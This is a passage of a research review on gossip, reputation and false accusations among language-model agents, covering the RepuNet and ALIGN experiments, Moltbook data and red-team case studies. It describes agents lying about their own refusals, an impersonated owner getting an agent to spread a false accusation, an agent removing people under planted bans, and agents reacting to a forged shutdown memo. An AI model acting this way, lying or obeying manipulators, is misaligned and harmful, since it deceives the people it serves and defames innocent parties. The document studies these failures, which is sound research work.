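The experiment shows that language-model agents can run the whole process, from an encounter to a rated report and a revised reputation, while cooperation stays high. It does not show that the ratings were right, because Ren and colleagues report no comparison between the credibility ratings and the truth of the gossip. They also did not instruct any agent to lie about others, so they did not test the credibility step against dishonesty.

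The comparison without gossip cannot isolate the effect of the credibility ratings, because it removes the reports and the ratings together. Cooperation might have been just as high if agents had rated every report "very credible", since most agents behaved well and most of the gossip was praise. Testing the ratings would require keeping the gossip and switching off only the credibility step. The paper's finding that dishonesty makes networks collapse does not address this either, because it concerns trustees who broke their agreements in the investment scenario without RepuNet, where agents did not gossip.

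The system already records most of the data needed to test the ratings' accuracy, including what each agent did and each listener's stored summary and rating. A researcher could sort the summaries into true and false and compare how often listeners rated each kind credible. If listeners rated 90% of true reports and 85% of false ones credible, the rating step would be almost useless, even if they gave sensible reasons every time. It would protect targets well if the rate for false reports fell to 20%. Mostly honest gossip may contain too few false reports to compare, so the researcher would also have to plant some. The hardest case for RepuNet would be a liar that always cooperates, because it would earn a reputation that makes listeners believe it. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* goes further than RepuNet here by adding malicious agents to a group that relies on gossip.

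## ALIGN: public gossip tested against colluding liars

Zhu, Lin and colleagues present ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network) in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* and test it against agents that lie about others. ALIGN puts all gossip on a log that every agent can read. Unlike RepuNet, it has no separate step in which listeners rate a report's credibility, so agents can discount a report only while deciding whom to help.

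### From an action to a public message

Each encounter has an actor, who makes a choice, and a witness, who sees it. All other agents are the audience and learn of the choice only from what the witness writes. In the donation game, the donor is the actor and the recipient is the witness.

1. The donor reads the public log and its own memory, then decides whether to help the recipient.
2. The recipient sees the decision, chooses a tone and writes a message of fewer than 150 words about the donor.
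3. The message goes into the log permanently, under the recipient's name.
4. Both agents write a reflection on how to serve their own interests and store it in private memory.
5. The two agents swap roles for their next round, each with a new partner.

Two modules, each a language model with its own prompt, produce this behaviour. The action module decides whether to help, and the gossip module writes the message. The five tones, from least to most confrontational, are praising, neutral, mocking, complaint and criticism. A mocking message might suggest that a donor who kept everything is building a secret stash, while criticism warns others not to trust the donor. Zhu and colleagues intend the harsher tones as a way for the witness to punish the donor without losing anything, and to warn the donor that others may refuse to help it.

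Unlike RepuNet's prompts, ALIGN's describe every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. They instruct witnesses to choose the tone and message that will maximize their own payoff, and include no instruction to be truthful.

### When gossip can support cooperation

Zhu and colleagues first work out when such agents could sustain cooperation by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent could gain by deviating at any point, whatever has happened before. Their four propositions cover games with and without a known end, and different rules about who learns what a donor did.

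If everyone knows which round is the last, universal defection is the only equilibrium, even when every action is public. The last donor gains nothing from a good reputation, so it refuses to give. Because it will refuse regardless, the donor before it also gains nothing from a good reputation, and the same argument applies back to the first round.

If the game has no fixed end but only the recipient sees the donor's choice, defection is still the only equilibrium, because the pair never meets again and no future partner knows what happened.

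If the game has no fixed end and all actions are public, cooperation can be an equilibrium when δ ≥ *c*/*b*, the condition for helping when reports are accurate. With a cost of 1, a benefit of 5 and a δ of 0.99, an agent that alternates between giving and receiving help can expect (δ*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ²), or about 198 points, over an endless game, while an agent that defects never receives help again and gets nothing more.

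The last proposition replaces public actions with gossip from recipients. The threshold stays the same because truthful recipients give future donors the information they would have had from watching the actions themselves.

Universal defection remains an equilibrium even with gossip. If donors ignore the log, a good report brings no benefit, so no one has a reason to earn one. Cooperation also collapses if all recipients send false messages. Gossip can therefore support cooperation in theory, but experiments are needed to find out whether language-model agents will use it that way.

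### Why a witness would tell the truth

Sending a message doesn't directly change the sender's payoff, so a self-interested witness needs some other reason to be honest. The proof gives it only a weak reason, which is that it gains nothing by lying. It gains nothing by honesty either, because other agents treat it according to reports about it, not what it writes about the donor. In the model by Wu and colleagues, such a witness is a gossiper with no stake in either party, and even slight rivalry with the donor would favour a false accusation. The pairing rule also protects liars, because the witness never again meets the donor, the only other agent that knows what happened.

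The agents gave a stronger reason for honesty in their reflections. After praising a donor, one agent running on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, reasoned that a negative message might reduce cooperation in general, and with it the donations it would receive later. This is plausible in a small group, but all members share the benefit of an honest log, while a rival who lied would keep the whole gain.

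The proof's strategy also has a gap. It tells a donor to refuse anyone with a reported defection. An honest recipient then reports that refusal as a defection, and the donor loses all future help. A self-interested donor would do better to help the defector and keep a clean record, so the punishment meant to deter defection would not happen. The "leading eight" norms avoid this problem by treating such refusals as justified. ALIGN's agents could do the same, since they can look up the recipient's record in the log.

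### Results in the donation game

The main experiment used nine agents and lasted 36 rounds, enough for every pair to meet once. Each agent was the donor four times and the recipient four times. In the version without a fixed end, the researchers told agents in the prompt that the game would continue indefinitely, but stopped it after 36 rounds. Each group ran on a single language model, and each result is an average of five runs.

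The table shows the share of rounds in which the donor helped. Zhu and colleagues classify the first four models as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and the other four as chat models. "DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner" and "DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat" are the same model with its thinking mode on and off.

| Model | No gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, δ = 0.5 | Gossip, δ = 0.1 | Gossip, known end |
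|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
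| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

At a δ of 0.99, every model cooperated more with gossip than without it. The size of the gain is uncertain for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3, whose averages of 0.60 and 0.69 have standard errors of 0.22 and 0.24.

The threshold *c*/*b* is 0.2 here, so gossip can support cooperation at a δ of 0.99 or 0.5, but not at 0.1 or when agents know the last round. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini followed this pattern closely. GPT-4o mini helped almost everyone once gossip was present, even when helping could not be in its interest. RepuNet's agents ran on the same model, so they too may have responded to the mere presence of reputations rather than to the consequences of a bad one.

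Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond more to incentives and are not inherently less cooperative. The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, which differ mainly at a δ of 0.1, where the version without thinking still helped in 27% of rounds. The other two reasoning models fit the conclusion less well. Kimi-K2 cooperated about half the time at a δ of 0.1, when it should have refused, and Qwen3 cooperated in only about a third of rounds at 0.5, when helping could have benefited it.

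The main prompts also explained how to find an equilibrium. Without this explanation, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini still cooperated in every round. Kimi-K2's cooperation rate fell to 0.46 and LLaMA 4 Maverick's to 0.58, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rose to 0.91. Removing the stored reflections instead reduced the rates for Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 to zero. For these models, whether gossip works seems to depend heavily on the prompt.

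Results also varied between games. In a smaller game where five agents met in pairs and both partners chose at once, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner again reached 1.00 with gossip, but LLaMA 4 Maverick reached only 0.17. In a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers, where only buyers posted reviews, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's sellers offered high quality 99% of the time with reviews and 11% without them. GPT-4o mini's agents earned about the same either way. In an investment game, Kimi-K2's agents invested nothing with or without gossip.

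### False praise and false criticism

No one told ordinary agents to lie, but some of their messages were false. In one, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent thanked Jack for cooperating after he had refused to help. In another, a Qwen3 agent received help from Jack, then wrote that he had defected and advised others not to cooperate with him. Both messages were fabrications, because each recipient's prompt included what Jack had done. Neither recipient had anything obvious to gain, so a mistake is at least as likely as a deliberate lie.

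Such messages about cooperators were rare. In the donation game, 97.6% of chat models' messages about a donor who had helped were praise, as were 99.4% of reasoning models' messages, so at most 2.4% and 0.6% were critical. After a refusal, 77.3% of chat models' messages were neutral and 74.5% of reasoning models' messages were critical, so at most 22.7% and 25.5% praised the defector. The true shares are probably lower, because the remaining messages also include other tones.

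These rates are far below what cooperation should be able to withstand. Setting *q* and *f* to the upper limits for chat models raises the minimum δ only from 0.20 to 0.27, well below the agents' δ of 0.99. Zhu and colleagues cite the high cooperation in these runs as evidence that ALIGN is robust to untruthful gossip, but the runs contained too little of it to be a hard test. Here too, tone is only a rough guide to whether a message is true.

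The contrast in tone between reasoning and chat models depends on only a few models. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never defected and o4-mini defected in only 2% of rounds, so nearly all the reasoning models' messages about defection must come from Kimi-K2 and Qwen3. Defection rates also imply that about three-quarters of the chat models' messages about defection come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the smaller game, the contrast almost disappeared. Reasoning models used a negative tone for 42.6% of defections and chat models for 38.2%, so more than half of the messages about defectors in both groups were neutral or favourable.

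### The silent defector and the colluders

In the simpler of two attacks, Zhu and colleagues added a "greedy" agent that always defects and never posts a message. Reasoning models criticized it in 92.2% of their messages about it, and chat models' messages about it were also mostly negative. This is better evidence on tone, because every model had a defector to write about. Agents helped the greedy agent less over 30 interactions than over eight, as bad reports about it accumulated. The attack tests whether agents act on true accusations, since the greedy agent neither lies nor disputes what others write.

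The other attack adds two colluders. They always defect, praise each other and falsely criticize the regular agents. The utility gap, which is the regular agents' average payoff minus the colluders', was positive for most of the eight models, so the colluders usually did worse.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this result to cross-validation, arguing that capable agents compare public reports with their own experience, discount the fabricated criticism and stop helping the attackers. But a positive gap could also arise if agents believed every lie.

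Suppose that two of the nine agents in the donation game collude and that only recipients post messages. On average, a regular agent donates three times to other regular agents, who praise it, and once to a colluder, who falsely accuses it, so it receives three good reports and one bad one. The two colluders act as donor eight times in total. Seven times they refuse a regular agent, who truthfully criticizes them, and once one colluder refuses the other, who falsely praises it. Each colluder therefore averages 3.5 bad reports and 0.5 good ones. Even if a listener couldn't detect lies, it would usually help the regular agents and refuse the colluders by weighting all reports equally and following the majority.

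A positive gap can also hide serious harm, because it compares the victims with their attackers and not with an unslandered group. In the same example, regular agents that always help one another and never help a colluder earn an average of 12 points each, while the colluders earn nothing. If slander stopped half the help among regular agents, they would average 6 points each. The gap would still be 6 points in their favour, even though slander had halved their earnings.

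To measure the effect of the lies, a researcher could run the experiment twice with the same two defectors, once with them silent and once with them spreading slander, and compare how often the regular agents helped one another. If the regular agents discounted false criticism, the two rates would be about the same.

Cross-validation is of limited use in this game anyway, because no pair meets twice and a donor has no experience of the recipient it is about to judge. Its experience is more useful for judging gossipers. If an agent helps a colluder and the colluder then reports a refusal, the agent knows the colluder lied and can distrust its other messages. Agents that did not witness the donation have no such proof. A colluder's praise for its partner also doesn't contradict what the partner's victims have seen, because the partner could have helped one agent and refused another.

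### A liar that helps everyone

The colluders' refusals to help make them easy to identify. A liar that always helped would earn four good reports from honest recipients, and listeners that followed the majority would keep helping it. It could still falsely accuse all four of its donors of defecting. Under the strategy in the proof, an agent loses all help after one reported defection, so the liar could cut off four of the other eight agents.

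Listeners that followed the majority would do better, since three good reports outweigh one false accusation. But early in the game, the accusation may be the only report about its target. It is also hard to refute, because every donation has only one witness and a false accusation against a helpful agent looks like a true report of an occasional lapse.

A listener could catch this liar by checking all of each gossiper's reports. If agents help 95% of the time and act independently, an honest recipient has about a one in 160,000 chance of meeting four refusals in four turns. Four accusations from one gossiper would therefore be very suspicious. This check would miss a liar that accused only one rival and reported everyone else truthfully.

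The colluders in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* defect in every round, so their failure doesn't show that ALIGN could stop a liar with a good record. The donation game also gives a liar little to gain, since an agent's payoff does not depend on doing better than others. A competitive game, such as a market in which sellers review one another, would give agents a motive to lie.

### When donors report on themselves

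In another test, donors could publish a true or false account of what they had done. This self-report can contradict the recipient's gossip, and the audience then has to decide which to believe. A self-report is not itself gossip, because the donor is describing its own actions.

The table compares cooperation with and without self-reports. Honesty is the share of rounds in which donors reported their own action truthfully. The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming that donors who helped always said so.

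| Model | Cooperation without self-reports | Cooperation with self-reports | Honesty | Share of refusals misreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | no refusals |
| o4-mini | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 | about 50% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.49 | about 65% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.88 | about 44% |
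| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 | nearly all |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.15 | nearly all |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.90 | about 34% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN still promotes cooperation for most models. Five of the eight kept cooperation above 0.7, but LLaMA 4 Maverick, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 largely or completely stopped cooperating. All three had cooperated much more when only recipients could post, so giving agents a way to lie about themselves can undermine gossip that otherwise works.

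The honesty figures also make some models look more truthful than they were, because a donor that helps has no reason to lie. GPT-4o mini scored 0.91, but it refused to help in only 8% of rounds and misreported its action in 9%, so it seems to have lied about nearly every refusal. The estimates for GPT-4o mini and o4-mini are rough because each rests on about a dozen refusals.

In the first round, one Qwen3 donor planned to refuse and then claim it had cooperated. It reasoned that the recipient would truthfully report the refusal, but that later agents might be unsure whom to believe. It judged that saving one point was worth the risk, and carried out the plan.

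Zhu and colleagues call this short-sighted because Qwen3's agents earned nothing. But all nine agents in that group ran on the same model, and all refused. The result shows that a group of such liars does badly, but not that one liar would do badly among honest agents. In an honest group, the liar would keep what it would have given up by helping, and might still receive help from agents that gave it the benefit of the doubt. A mixed group would show whether listeners generally believe the recipient over the donor.

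### Does gossip need language?

ALIGN's messages can include reasons and warnings as well as the donor's action. To test how much this extra content matters, the researchers replaced each message with a single 0 or 1. In one version, the prompt defined 1 as approval and 0 as a warning. In the other, the signals had no agreed meaning.

Without an agreed meaning, cooperation fell from 0.98 to 0.20 for o4-mini, from 0.94 to 0.10 for LLaMA 4 Maverick and from 0.73 to 0.03 for Kimi-K2. One o4-mini donor refused because it saw no guarantee that anyone would reward a good signal. GPT-4o mini, which tended to help everyone, stayed at 0.99.

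Giving the binary signals an agreed meaning restored most of the cooperation. Four models reached at least 0.99, matching or beating their results with full messages. The other four did worse than with full messages: LLaMA 4 Maverick reached 0.81, Kimi-K2 0.56, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 0.47 and Qwen3 0.36. None of these four shortfalls is larger than about 1.2 times its standard error, so when agents agree on the meaning, there is only weak evidence for Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that binary signals cannot replace open-ended gossip. The clearer advantage of language is that agents already know what praise and criticism mean, so nobody has to design a code for each new game.

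This comparison used ordinary agents, so it doesn't show whether language helps or hurts when some agents set out to lie. Unlike a false 0, a written accusation can contain details that a listener could check, but it can also be more persuasive. For example, the Qwen3 agent that falsely accused Jack presented its message as a duty to the community and told others how to treat him.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* warns that reputation systems of this kind could enable malicious defamation, unfairly exclude individuals or amplify biases if developers deploy them without safeguards. It recommends ways to verify what agents share, and its lay summary also calls for safeguards against false gossip and misuse. ALIGN has no such check, since no agent can look up a record of what a donor did.

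Agents currently read the entire log, which would become too long with thousands of members, so Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages relevant to the current partner. This could make lies harder to detect. If agents retrieved only messages about the partner, they would see an accusation without seeing that its author had accused everyone else too. Retrieving each accuser's other messages as well would preserve this evidence but lengthen the prompt.

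## Accusations and rumours in running communities of agents

The agents in RepuNet and ALIGN gossiped because researchers had built gossip into the task. Neither design can show how often agents judge others when nobody asks them to, or how a community responds to a planted accusation. Other researchers have studied communities that run for days or weeks, in which agents have memories, tools and many partners. These communities are closer to real use, but researchers have less control over who says what, and why.

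### How often agents gossip unprompted

Hua and colleagues looked for gossip on Moltbook, the forum where only agents can post, in a snapshot of its first seven weeks (27 January to 16 March 2026). They started with 2.1 million posts and removed about 449,000 from automated token channels and from communities with almost no replies. They compared the rest with 1.3 million posts written between 2004 and 2024 on six boards of PTT, a large Taiwanese forum for people. They chose PTT over Reddit, which would have matched Moltbook's language, because Moltbook copies Reddit's format and any similarity might have been imitation.

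A post counted as gossip only if it judged a specific absent party. This excluded neutral mentions and criticism addressed directly to its target, which Hua and colleagues class as confrontation. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 applied this definition to 1,500 random posts from each forum. On a subsample of 100 posts, its agreement with two human annotators was moderate, about the same as their agreement with each other.

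The model found gossip in 37 Moltbook posts (2.5%) and 531 PTT posts (35.4%). Much of the human gossip was about politicians and celebrities. If gossip about human public figures is excluded, the rates are 2.3% and 13.8%, so people gossiped six times as often as agents. But 860 of the 1,500 Moltbook posts still contained machine-generated token text. If those posts are also excluded, the agents' rate rises to 5.3%, and people gossiped 2.6 times as often.

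The ratio also depends heavily on which human boards the researchers chose. With celebrities excluded, the rate was 59.6% on a relationship board and 1.4% on a basketball board, compared with 5.3% among the agents. The basketball comparison is uneven because excluding celebrities removes the players, while famous agents on Moltbook still count as peers. Even so, a forum's subject seems to affect the rate at least as much as whether people or agents write the posts.

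If 2.5% of the remaining 1.7 million posts were gossip, agents wrote about 41,000 such posts in seven weeks, so even a low rate can mean many accusations. In the random sample, agents judged another agent in 65% of the gossip and their own human operator in 22%. RepuNet's gossip was mostly praise, but Hua and colleagues call the Moltbook talk about other agents "documentary critique".

### Posts that owners may have steered

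An agent's owner may have decided what it posts on Moltbook. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, and gave them access to Moltbook. The owner sets up files that describe the agent's personality and standing instructions, and OpenClaw adds these files to every prompt. The owner can also tell the agent what to post. Humans initiated most of the agents' actions in this study, and the agents rarely pursued goals unprompted, even when told to act autonomously.

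An accusation on Moltbook may therefore come from the agent's own assessment or from an owner with a grudge, and readers usually cannot tell which from the text. This makes the 2.5% hard to interpret as a rate of spontaneous gossip. Owners may have raised the rate by asking for gossip, and may have lowered it by using their agents' accounts to promote tokens. A listener who wants to discount a biased report also has to consider the interests of both the agent and its owner.

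### How the speakers say they know

Hua and colleagues also recorded whether each judgement came with a source. The table covers gossip about peers, who are fellow agents on Moltbook and mostly partners, friends and colleagues on PTT. The researchers found many of the Moltbook posts by searching for keywords, including "receipts", which could favour posts that cite evidence. The last column therefore shows only posts from random samples.

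| Stated source | People (423 cases) | Agents (133 cases) | Agents, random posts only (22 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker saw it | 49.2% | 17.3% | 9.1% |
| Quotation or document | 8.7% | 36.8% | 36.4% |
| Someone else's account | 18.4% | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| No source given | 23.6% | 33.8% | 50.0% |

The agents cited quotations, screenshots and logs far more often than people did. A listener can check a log more easily than a speaker's claim to have seen something. But the coding records only that a post offered a source, so an invented log excerpt counts the same as a real one. In the random posts, half the judgements gave no source.

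The contrast is probably due largely to subject matter. One relationship board supplied 404 of the 423 human cases, and people who complain about a partner naturally describe what they saw. Agents know each other mainly through text, which they can quote. The categories are also unreliable. The two human annotators agreed on the type of source little more often than chance, so small differences in the table are not meaningful.

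Rumour of the "I heard that" kind was the only source in at most 1% of cases on either forum. In the study with written scenarios, second-hand phrasing was associated with false information, so listeners lose a warning sign when an agent makes a bare assertion instead.

### Replies that mostly agree

A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the replies to gossip. Of the 61 Moltbook threads with a usable reply, 21.3% contained at least one challenge to the original judgement, compared with 65.1% of 169 PTT threads. Once one reply had agreed, 83.6% of Moltbook threads and 44.7% of PTT threads never received a dissenting one.

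Moltbook threads were shorter, leaving less room for dissent, but this explains little of the gap. Among threads with at least three usable replies, 27.8% on Moltbook and 65.5% on PTT contained a challenge. The classifier's errors matter more. After correcting for those that human annotators found, Hua and colleagues estimate that challenges appeared in 1.5 to 3.6 times as many human threads as Moltbook threads. When they counted individual replies instead of threads, the difference could disappear.

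Replies asking for names, details or proof were rarer still, appearing in 8.3% of the human threads but only one of the 85 Moltbook threads. This is the study's closest measure of verification, and it suggests that agents seldom publicly ask an accuser to support a claim. Agents might still have opened a linked document before agreeing, or doubted a claim without saying so. Almost half of the Moltbook replies had been deleted or were off topic, including spam and advertisements.

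The study also did not establish which accusations were true, so it cannot show whether agreeing with them was a mistake. A test of credulity needs an accusation that researchers know to be false. The study used Claude models to judge posts that other Claude models may have written, so the judges and the writers could have the same blind spots.

### A false accusation against an agent

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes such a test on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent represented a person and ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 families. The agents had been active for weeks and could post on a forum, send messages, trade and vote on one another's posts. They had earned reputations through these votes, and a low score restricted an agent's access to some tools.

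A researcher acting as an attacker got one agent to post a baseless warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously. The attacker then prompted a few more agents to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some agents added false details, for example that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

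These numbers overstate how many agents joined in of their own accord. The agent that posted the warning wrote 108 of the comments, so the other 41 commenters averaged fewer than five each. The attacker had recruited some of the supporters and supplied some of the invented corroboration. More than half of the community did not comment. The counts also cover only comments and votes, so they don't show whether agents later refused to trade with the target.

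The test still shows how one invented claim can come to look like many reports. Dozens of comments repeated the claim, but copied accusations add no evidence, so together they justified no more suspicion than the first. A listener who counted accusers would have become more suspicious. The agent's owner had neither written nor approved the original warning, and nothing in the activity pointed to the attacker, so a listener who asked about motives would have examined the wrong party.

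Votes can make this worse. On a platform where agents with low scores lose their tools, an agent that questions a popular accusation risks losing its own. The only reported dissenter was right, but its comment scored lower than the invented ones, so a reader who judged comments by score would have given it less weight.

### An order to spread an accusation

Shapira and colleagues tested what an agent does when the accusation seems to come from its owner. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small group of agents misbehave. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an email account, persistent memory and control of its own virtual machine. The agents talked to people and one another on Discord.

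Case Study 11 took place after the two weeks ended. A researcher impersonated the owner of Ash, one of the Kimi agents, and falsely told Ash that a named person was planning serious harm. The researcher asked Ash to warn all its email contacts and to get other agents to write about the accusation on Moltbook. Ash emailed its full mailing list and others. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but the forum had temporarily suspended its account for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several participants in the study contacted the researcher about the message.

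A diagram of the case states that the accused person's reputation suffered among agents and the public. However, the recorded events show only that the accusation reached many people and that some of them asked about it or complained of spam, not that anyone believed it. The case also provides little evidence about whether agents spread accusations on their own initiative, since Ash was following what it took to be an order.

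Before sending the emails, Ash could have checked whether the request came from its owner and whether the accusation was true. The first check offers some protection, since several researchers had failed to impersonate an owner before one found a method that worked. But only the second check, which Ash did not do, could have protected the accused person from a real owner who was mistaken or malicious.

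In an earlier case, the same agent acted on accusations that it had no evidence for. A researcher who was not its owner persuaded Ash to keep its rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added a list of "banned members" with supposed offences such as violence and breaches of privacy. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed the listed people from the Discord server, including some of the researchers. The accusations had arrived as part of Ash's rules, so nobody had to convince it that the people were guilty.

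In another test, an agent refused to post a fake system notice on Moltbook. It decoded a hidden instruction in the notice, recognized that the instruction would make other agents leak data and spread false information, and kept refusing when the researcher disguised the request in other ways. Perhaps agents recognize a technical trick more easily than a plain accusation from someone who appears to be in charge. The evidence is thin, because the researchers tried many versions of the trick but report only one such accusation, and the agents may have run on different models.

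### A warning that helped

Case Study 16 came before the experiment with Ash and inspired it. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira, the two agents on Claude Opus 4.6, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Their owner later reminded them to check their email, and both posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. After reading Mira's summary, Doug warned that the researcher had tried the same thing on both of them. Doug called this social engineering, an attempt to manipulate them into giving access. Mira agreed, asked the owner for guidance and said it would refuse such requests from the researcher in future.

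Doug's warning was also gossip, but it had better evidence behind it than the accusation in Case Study 11. Doug had received the request directly, and Mira could compare the warning with its own record of what the researcher had asked, so the facts came from two separate encounters. The interpretation came only from Doug, but it was correct, because the researcher was testing whether she could manipulate the agents.

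Shapira and colleagues class the case among the failed attacks, although Mira had already moved the file and displayed its directories before Doug warned it, so the warning could only prevent a repeat. They found the agents' exchange encouraging but potentially risky. An honest colleague who needed the same file moved could have been given the same label, and Mira would have had the same reasons to accept it.

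The two cases differ in too many ways to compare directly. Ash ran on a different model from Doug, believed it was following its owner's orders and had no experience of the accused person. Any of these differences could explain why Ash's message did harm and Doug's did good. Separating them requires controlled tests that vary whether a claim can be checked.

Doug and Mira also showed how an apparently careful check can fail. In Case Study 15, a researcher emailed both agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. The agents correctly rejected the claim, and confirmed their view by asking the Discord account, which replied that it was still their owner. An impostor could have sent the same reply. Each agent then took the other's agreement as support, although both relied on the same account. An accused party's reply is independent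 of the accuser, but it doesn't help establish whether the accusation is true if an innocent party and a guilty one would give the same answer.

### A forged memo in simulated towns

Emergence AI, an American company, put false information into whole communities at once. It ran eight virtual towns with ten agents each. According to Inc. Russia, seven towns each used a single model: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Max, Mistral Medium 3.5 or DeepSeek v4 Pro. The eighth mixed models. Agents earned a digital currency, built tools and voted. They could amend their town's constitution if 70% of living agents agreed. Most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21. The Grok town ended on the fourth day after all its agents ran out of energy, so at most 70 agents were left for the later tests.

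On the tenth day, every agent saw a forged memo in the name of the town's administrator. It claimed that humans were preparing a law that would shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. This was a rumour about people's plans rather than an accusation against another agent, but as with an accusation, the agents had to choose between checking an alarming claim and acting on it.

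Techno-Science reports that in every affected world, some agents acted on the information or published it before verifying it. In the Gemini town, agents passed an act to preserve their legacy 78 minutes after the memo appeared. Over the next five days they approved several constitutional amendments, including one that abolished the central bank. In the DeepSeek town, several agents did check the information, and they published a denial after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version continued to circulate. The Claude town's agents took two days to deny it publicly.

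The press accounts give results by town, and "some agents" could mean two or nine out of ten, so the accounts do not show whether a typical agent can be relied on. The later amendments are weaker evidence than the 78-minute vote, because a community may change its constitution for many reasons.

Acting before checking can be reasonable if delay is dangerous and the action risks little. An agent that hears of an imminent shutdown loses little by saving a copy of its records. But the memo described a law still in preparation, which left time to check. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that the company built for an earlier study of five such worlds. The platform gives agents more than 120 tools, along with access to news services and the internet. If the eight towns ran on the same platform, their agents could have searched for the law before voting.

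In another attack on the same towns, between the fourth and seventh days, agents received messages containing malicious links or instructions. Agents in all seven surviving towns recognized the threat and warned others, yet some kept interacting with the material or saved it to memory as useful information. One tried a malicious link again about 46 hours after the attack ended. An agent that calls a report dubious may therefore still act on it, so Mira's promise to refuse the researcher in future is weaker evidence than a refusal would have been.

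The link and the memo both remained influential after the attack ended. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) treats this persistence as a separate problem from spread and examines whether stopping the source also stops its effects. It describes how a fabricated claim can move through messages, private memories, and searchable articles that agents publish. These articles can mislead even a careful agent, which may search for confirmation, find an article that another agent wrote after hearing the same rumour, and mistake it for an independent source.

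### An accusation on a public sign

Cognizant's *Trick, Treat, or Trust?* (2026) follows one accusation through a small community in more detail. It recounts Haunted Hollow, a Halloween simulation that the technology company published to illustrate its TerraLingua software. This was a single run with one model, not a controlled experiment, so its events are anecdotes. Sixteen agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 played eight house owners, who started with 14 candies each, and eight monsters, who started with one each. Every step used energy, and candy restored it. Agents could post signs that anyone could read or rewrite.

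One house owner, Silas, kept a public log of visitors and described Amenhotep, a mummy, in it as suspicious and likely to flatter, and later as a confirmed deceiver. When Amenhotep dropped its grand manner and began to speak plainly, Silas took the change as further evidence of manipulation.

Silas counted both plain speech and flattery as evidence that Amenhotep was deceitful, so nothing in the mummy's manner could have cleared it. Either is evidence of deceit only if deceivers are more likely than honest visitors to use it. Silas publicly withdrew the judgement after reading a written statement in which Amenhotep accounted for the candy it had received. However, the statement was Amenhotep's own account, and a persuasive liar could have written one too.

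The correction did not reach Ebenezer, another house owner. Ebenezer's sign still listed Amenhotep among the visitors Ebenezer refused, although its memory recorded an earlier gift of candy to the mummy. The two signs were not connected, so a withdrawal on one did not change the other.

Agents could also edit the signs that described them. In one entry, Silas called another resident, Hecuba, a predator for pressing a starving zombie to repay a debt. Hecuba rewrote the entry to present its conduct as reform, and Silas changed it back. Because each edit replaced the previous version, a visitor reading the log would have seen either the accusation or the defence, depending on when it arrived, and nothing to show that the entry was disputed.

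A rumour that accused no one also spread. Ebenezer announced that dawn was coming, then that it had come, and others joined in and said farewell. The simulation had announced no sunrise and kept running. A monster with five energy and no candy noted that it no longer needed to worry because the night was ending. It later ran out of energy while other residents still had candy. Cognizant does not claim that the false dawn alone caused this.

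## Whether agents discount claims they cannot verify

On Microsoft's platform, agents helped spread a baseless accusation. In the file-moving case, Mira was right to accept Doug's warning. An agent that distrusted every report would not have spread the accusation, but it would also have ignored the warning. An experiment that uses only false reports therefore cannot distinguish an agent that rejects only false reports from one that rejects every report.

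The experiments that test both sides concern advice or disputed facts. How far their results apply to gossip depends on what the listener can check. An agent can redo a calculation, but it usually cannot check what happened between two strangers.

### Suspicion and discernment

Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying decisions under uncertainty, separates sensitivity from bias. It assumes that each report produces some degree of conviction in the listener, who accepts the report if that conviction passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average conviction produced by true reports and by false ones, measured in standard deviations. Bias is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative bias means the listener accepts reports readily, and a positive bias means it is reluctant to accept them.

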